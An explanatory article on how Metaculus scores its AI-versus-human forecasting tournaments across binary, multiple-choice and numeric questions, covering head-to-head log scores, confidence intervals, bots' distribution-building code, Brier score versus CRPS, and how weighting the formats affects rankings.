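When a tournament mixes formats, the organiser has to combine scores from all of them into one result. Metaculus has had to do this since early 2025 in its tournaments between AI systems and people. These match a team of ten "Pros", forecasters it selects for their track records and clear explanations, against a team of ten AI systems, or bots. A typical bot searches for news, prompts one or more language models for a forecast and submits the answer. Metaculus picks the ten bots that scored best on questions the Pros weren't given.

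### The head-to-head score

Metaculus first merges each team's forecasts into one, by the same rules as the Community Prediction but without extra weight for recent forecasts. It then compares the two results as they stand when the question closes:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the AI team gave it 60% and the Pros gave it 75%, the score is 100 × ln(0.8), or −22. A negative score means the Pros did better. The formula is the peer score for a contest with two participants, so numeric questions use probability densities, and their results are presumably halved, as in the peer score.

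The table gives the AI team's average score in each format, with the number of questions in brackets. The figures come from Metaculus's analyses of the first and second quarters of 2025 and of spring 2026.

| Tournament | Binary | Multiple-choice | Numeric | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −37.5 (24) | −8.7 (20) | −17.7 (96) |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −32.9 (17) | −23.2 (21) | −20.03 (93) |
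| Spring 2026 | −2.51 (63) | −5.02 (9) | +3.47 (21) | −1.25 (99) |

The overall average includes six more numeric questions from the spring tournament, but the +3.47 figure apparently doesn't. For the totals to match, the AI team must have averaged about +1 on those six.

The halving makes it hard to compare scores across formats. Without it, numeric would have been the AI team's worst format in the second quarter of 2025, with a score of −46.4 compared with −32.9 for multiple choice. The multiple-choice score means that the team typically gave the actual outcome 72% as much probability as the Pros did. The halved numeric score, −23.2, is closer to zero but means that the team typically gave the actual outcome only 63% as much density.

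### How much can 9 or 21 questions show?

For all 99 spring questions together, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to +2.37. An interval that wide implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the spread was the same in every format, the intervals would be roughly these:

| Format, spring 2026 | Average | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
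| Binary (63 questions) | −2.5 | −7 to +2 |
| Multiple-choice (9 questions) | −5.0 | −19 to +9 |
| Numeric (21 questions) | +3.5 | −5 to +12 |

All three intervals include zero, so the results don't show that either team was better in any format. They also don't show that the AI team was better at numeric questions than at binary ones. With scores this spread out, it would take more than 100 numeric questions to distinguish an average of +3.47 from zero. The intervals are only a guide, because the numeric scores failed a normality test, which is why Metaculus published no interval for them.

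The second quarter of 2025 supports the stronger conclusion that the Pros were probably better in every format. Scores varied more, with a standard deviation of about 42 points, but the Pros' lead was so large that the same calculation puts all three intervals below zero. The 18-point gap between binary and multiple choice could still be due to chance.

Average scores also don't show how often each team won or by how much. In spring 2026, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team often won by a larger margin. If a coin toss had decided each question, a split that lopsided would occur in only about one in a hundred tournaments. The Pros therefore seem to have been slightly better on a typical question, but lost most of that advantage on a few where they were badly wrong.

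*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result in the latest tournament. The AI team averaged −0.26, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The change since spring was not statistically significant either. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, the Pros still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

Other evidence that AI has caught up comes mostly from binary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from a benchmark that, according to Metaculus, uses only binary questions. The writer Scott Alexander concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. He thinks researchers should next measure how well that success carries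 over to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### From binary questions to all three formats

Metaculus's first two tournaments, in the second half of 2024, were also entirely binary. Metaculus rewrote numeric questions as binary ones. For example, instead of asking for a US GDP figure, it asked whether the figure would be above 2% and whether it would be above 4%. It wanted to test the bots' reasoning, and its programming interface for numeric forecasts was complicated enough to interfere with that.

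Splitting a number into several binary questions means that one mistake can cost points several times. A bot that expects far too little growth will do badly at every threshold. Metaculus therefore gave each question in a group of N linked questions a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three linked questions are each weighted 0.5, so together they count as 1.5 questions. Six are each weighted 0.4 and count as 2.4. These weights, along with lower ones for repeated or similar questions, had a big effect on the provisional ranking in September 2024. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, and another fell from 18th to 36th despite answering more than 100 questions. A numeric question avoids most of the problem of weighting linked questions because the whole distribution gets a single score.

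The AI team's overall score fell from −8.9 to −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025, when numeric and multiple-choice questions were introduced. The team's average on binary questions was −9.8, about the same as before, so the overall drop doesn't mean the bots had got worse. Multiple-choice questions made up a quarter of the total but accounted for more than half of the points the team lost.

The new formats also changed which bot won. Metaculus's *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* reports that the platform's own bot, a short prompt running on OpenAI's o1, came first overall but only fifth on the binary questions. Its competitors apparently did worse on the unfamiliar formats.

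The change in the mix of formats explains little of the later improvement, even though multiple-choice questions became rarer. With spring 2026's mix, the AI team's average in the second quarter of 2025 would have been about −19 instead of −20.

### What a numeric answer requires

A bot can answer a binary question with one number, but for a numeric question it has to supply the 201 points of a cumulative distribution. Most bots get a few quantiles from a language model and use code to build the full distribution from them.

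Suppose a model forecasts a company's revenue and gives a 10% quantile of $20 billion, a median of $30 billion and a 90% quantile of $50 billion. The code first has to check that the values increase and are in the right unit. One bot maker told Metaculus that about 30% of the bot's individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, compared with 3% on binary questions. The numeric and multiple-choice failures usually came from errors such as quantiles in the wrong order. Another bot maker's biggest loss came from a unit error involving millions.

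The code then has to fill in the curve between the quantiles. Straight lines are the simplest choice, but they make the density jump. Here the density would be 4% per billion just below $30 billion and 2% just above, so a tiny difference in the outcome would change the peer score by 100 × ln(2) / 2, or 35 points. Some bots use PCHIP, which joins the points with smooth cubic curves that never turn downwards. It gives a density of about 2.8% per billion on both sides of $30 billion. According to Metaculus, one successful bot maker preferred to ask the model for a mean and a standard deviation. This avoids the jump by fixing the shape of the curve in advance.

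The quantiles also leave 10% of the probability below $20 billion and 10% above $50 billion, and the code needs the question's range to determine how far to spread it. In the second quarter of 2025, the prompt for Metaculus's own bots didn't mention the range, and some of their forecasts fell almost entirely outside it. Metaculus's system rejects such forecasts, so the bots received no score for some of their worst answers. The website stops people from entering equally bad forecasts.

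Bots can also gain an advantage by writing all 201 points by program. If the answer must be a whole number, a bot can put all its probability in the cells that contain whole numbers and none in the others, which people can't easily do by hand. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution". One spring 2026 question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, with a range from 0 to 150. The range has 151 whole numbers and 200 cells, so this method would raise the density at the right answer by about a third and the peer score by 14 points, without any better knowledge of deliveries. Metaculus converts questions like this to its discrete format when it notices the problem.

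The numeric results therefore depend partly on software. Better code may explain some of the AI team's improvement from −23.2 to +3.47, but the language models and their searches also improved in that time, and the published averages don't separate these causes. Software also caused problems with multiple choice in the second quarter of 2025, when many bots shared faulty code for reading their own answers and Metaculus had to relaunch eight questions.

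### Were forecasters better at continuous questions?

The head-to-head score uses logarithms in every format, but Metaculus's 2023 review of its AI questions, the source of the average CRPS figures quoted earlier, had to compare scores from two different rules. It scored 64 binary questions with the Brier score and 88 numeric and date questions, which it called "continuous", with the CRPS. Lower scores are better under both rules. The review responded to a claim that Metaculus's binary forecasts about AI were close to chance. It tested the Community Prediction and the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme.

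| | Brier score, binary | CRPS, continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus concluded that forecasters had done considerably better on continuous questions than on binary ones. It argued that Brier scores and the CRPS are roughly comparable because, when a question's range has length 1, the CRPS is the average Brier score over every possible threshold. That relationship holds, but many of the thresholds are easy to forecast. If a benchmark score will probably be around 50%, it takes no skill to predict that it will be above 3%. Even the baseline, which uses no information about the question, scores better on continuous questions.

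Measuring the improvement over each baseline is fairer. For the Community Prediction, the improvements are:

- Binary: (0.25 − 0.207) / 0.25 = 17%
- Continuous: (0.172 − 0.096) / 0.172 = 44%

Continuous questions still come out well ahead, but the percentages aren't fully comparable either, because the same knowledge can produce different improvements on different questions. Suppose a forecaster knows that a benchmark score will be between 40% and 60% and considers every value in between equally likely. On a numeric question with a range from 0% to 100%, their CRPS would average 0.033, compared with 0.087 for a forecast spread evenly over the whole range, an improvement of 62%. On the binary question "Will the score be above 50%?", they can only answer 50%, which doesn't improve on the baseline. If the threshold were 70%, they could answer 0% and improve on the baseline by 100%.

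A wider range makes forecasters look more skilled, as it does with Metaculus's baseline score. If the benchmark score turns out to be 50%, a forecast of exactly 55% is 40% better than an even spread from 0% to 100%, but 20% worse than an even spread from 25% to 75%.

The binary baseline has a different weakness. It ignores how often questions resolve Yes. About 70% of the questions in Metaculus's main feed resolve No. If the same share of the AI questions resolved No, someone who answered 30% every time would have a Brier score of 0.21, almost the same as the Community Prediction's.

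The binary forecasts were not necessarily poor, because the questions may have been hard. Metaculus points out that a perfectly calibrated forecaster also scores worse than 0.207 on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. To find out whether people forecast better in one format, an organiser would have to ask randomly assigned groups about the same events in both formats, with thresholds chosen in advance.

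### When the winner changes

On continuous questions, the Community Prediction did better than the Metaculus Prediction, the other combined forecast, by both CRPS and log score. It was about 7% better by CRPS, and its log score was 0.969 against 0.842. Higher log scores are better on Metaculus's track record page. A reader commenting on the review had assumed that lower was better and concluded that the Community Prediction was 13% worse by log score, but later corrected the comment.

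The Metaculus Prediction beat the Community Prediction on binary questions but lost to it on continuous ones. Metaculus's reply to the comment gives a likely reason for part of this difference. On the continuous questions with the largest errors, the Community Prediction was already overconfident, and the Metaculus Prediction added to the error by making it more extreme. The log score penalises such overconfidence more heavily than the CRPS does.

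But changing from one rule to the other can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, a question about a benchmark score has a range of 0% to 100%, and the actual score is 51%.

| Forecast | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 40% to 50% | −4.6 | 0.043 |
| Evenly spread from 0% to 100% | 0 | 0.083 |

The narrow forecast missed by one point. By CRPS it is about twice as good as an uninformed forecast, but its log score is nearly as bad as Metaculus allows. It would have been the better forecast for someone who only needed a rough figure, but it would have badly misled someone relying on the score not to exceed 50%.

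### Weighting the formats

Which of the review's two combined forecasts scores better overall also depends on how much weight continuous questions get. If an organiser averages the raw Brier score and CRPS, the Community Prediction comes out ahead only when continuous questions have more than 78% of the weight. If the organiser averages improvements over the baselines instead, the threshold falls to 71%.

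The 2022 Autocast forecasting competition for AI systems added up one score for each format. Its test set had 826 true-or-false, 356 numeric and 182 multiple-choice questions. In *Same weight for each question type?* (2022), a participant called matravox argued that the true-or-false score should count for more because it covered more questions. The organisers replied that they wanted progress in all three formats, and that true-or-false questions would otherwise dominate.

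Weighting by the number of questions and using a plain sum are both reasonable. Weighting would have given true-or-false questions 61% of the total and multiple choice only 13%. With the plain sum, each multiple-choice question counted 4.5 times as much as a true-or-false one, so luck on a few multiple-choice questions mattered more.

Simply adding up scores also doesn't guarantee that each format has equal influence on the ranking. If the entrants' binary scores differ by 0.02 and their numeric scores by 0.20, the numeric questions will mostly decide the ranking. An organiser can prevent this by dividing each format's scores by their spread, but then one very poor entry can change the spread and alter the order of the other entrants.

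Metaculus counts every Pro-versus-AI question equally, whatever its format. The table shows what the AI team's average would have been under two other choices.

| Weighting | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every question counts equally | −20.0 | −1.25 |
| Every format counts equally | −23.6 | −1.4 |
| Every question counts equally, numeric scores not halved | −25.2 | −0.4 |

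The Pros lead in every case, and the gap shrinks by about the same amount, so the main finding doesn't depend on the weights. But weighting the formats equally would have made the confidence interval for the spring result about a third wider, because each of the nine multiple-choice questions would have counted seven times as much as a binary one.

A different weighting of the formats could easily reverse a gap as small as the summer's −0.26. Metaculus argued in 2024 that organisers should commit to a scoring method before collecting forecasts, because once the results are in, someone can usually find a method that favours their preferred side. The same applies to the weights for each format.
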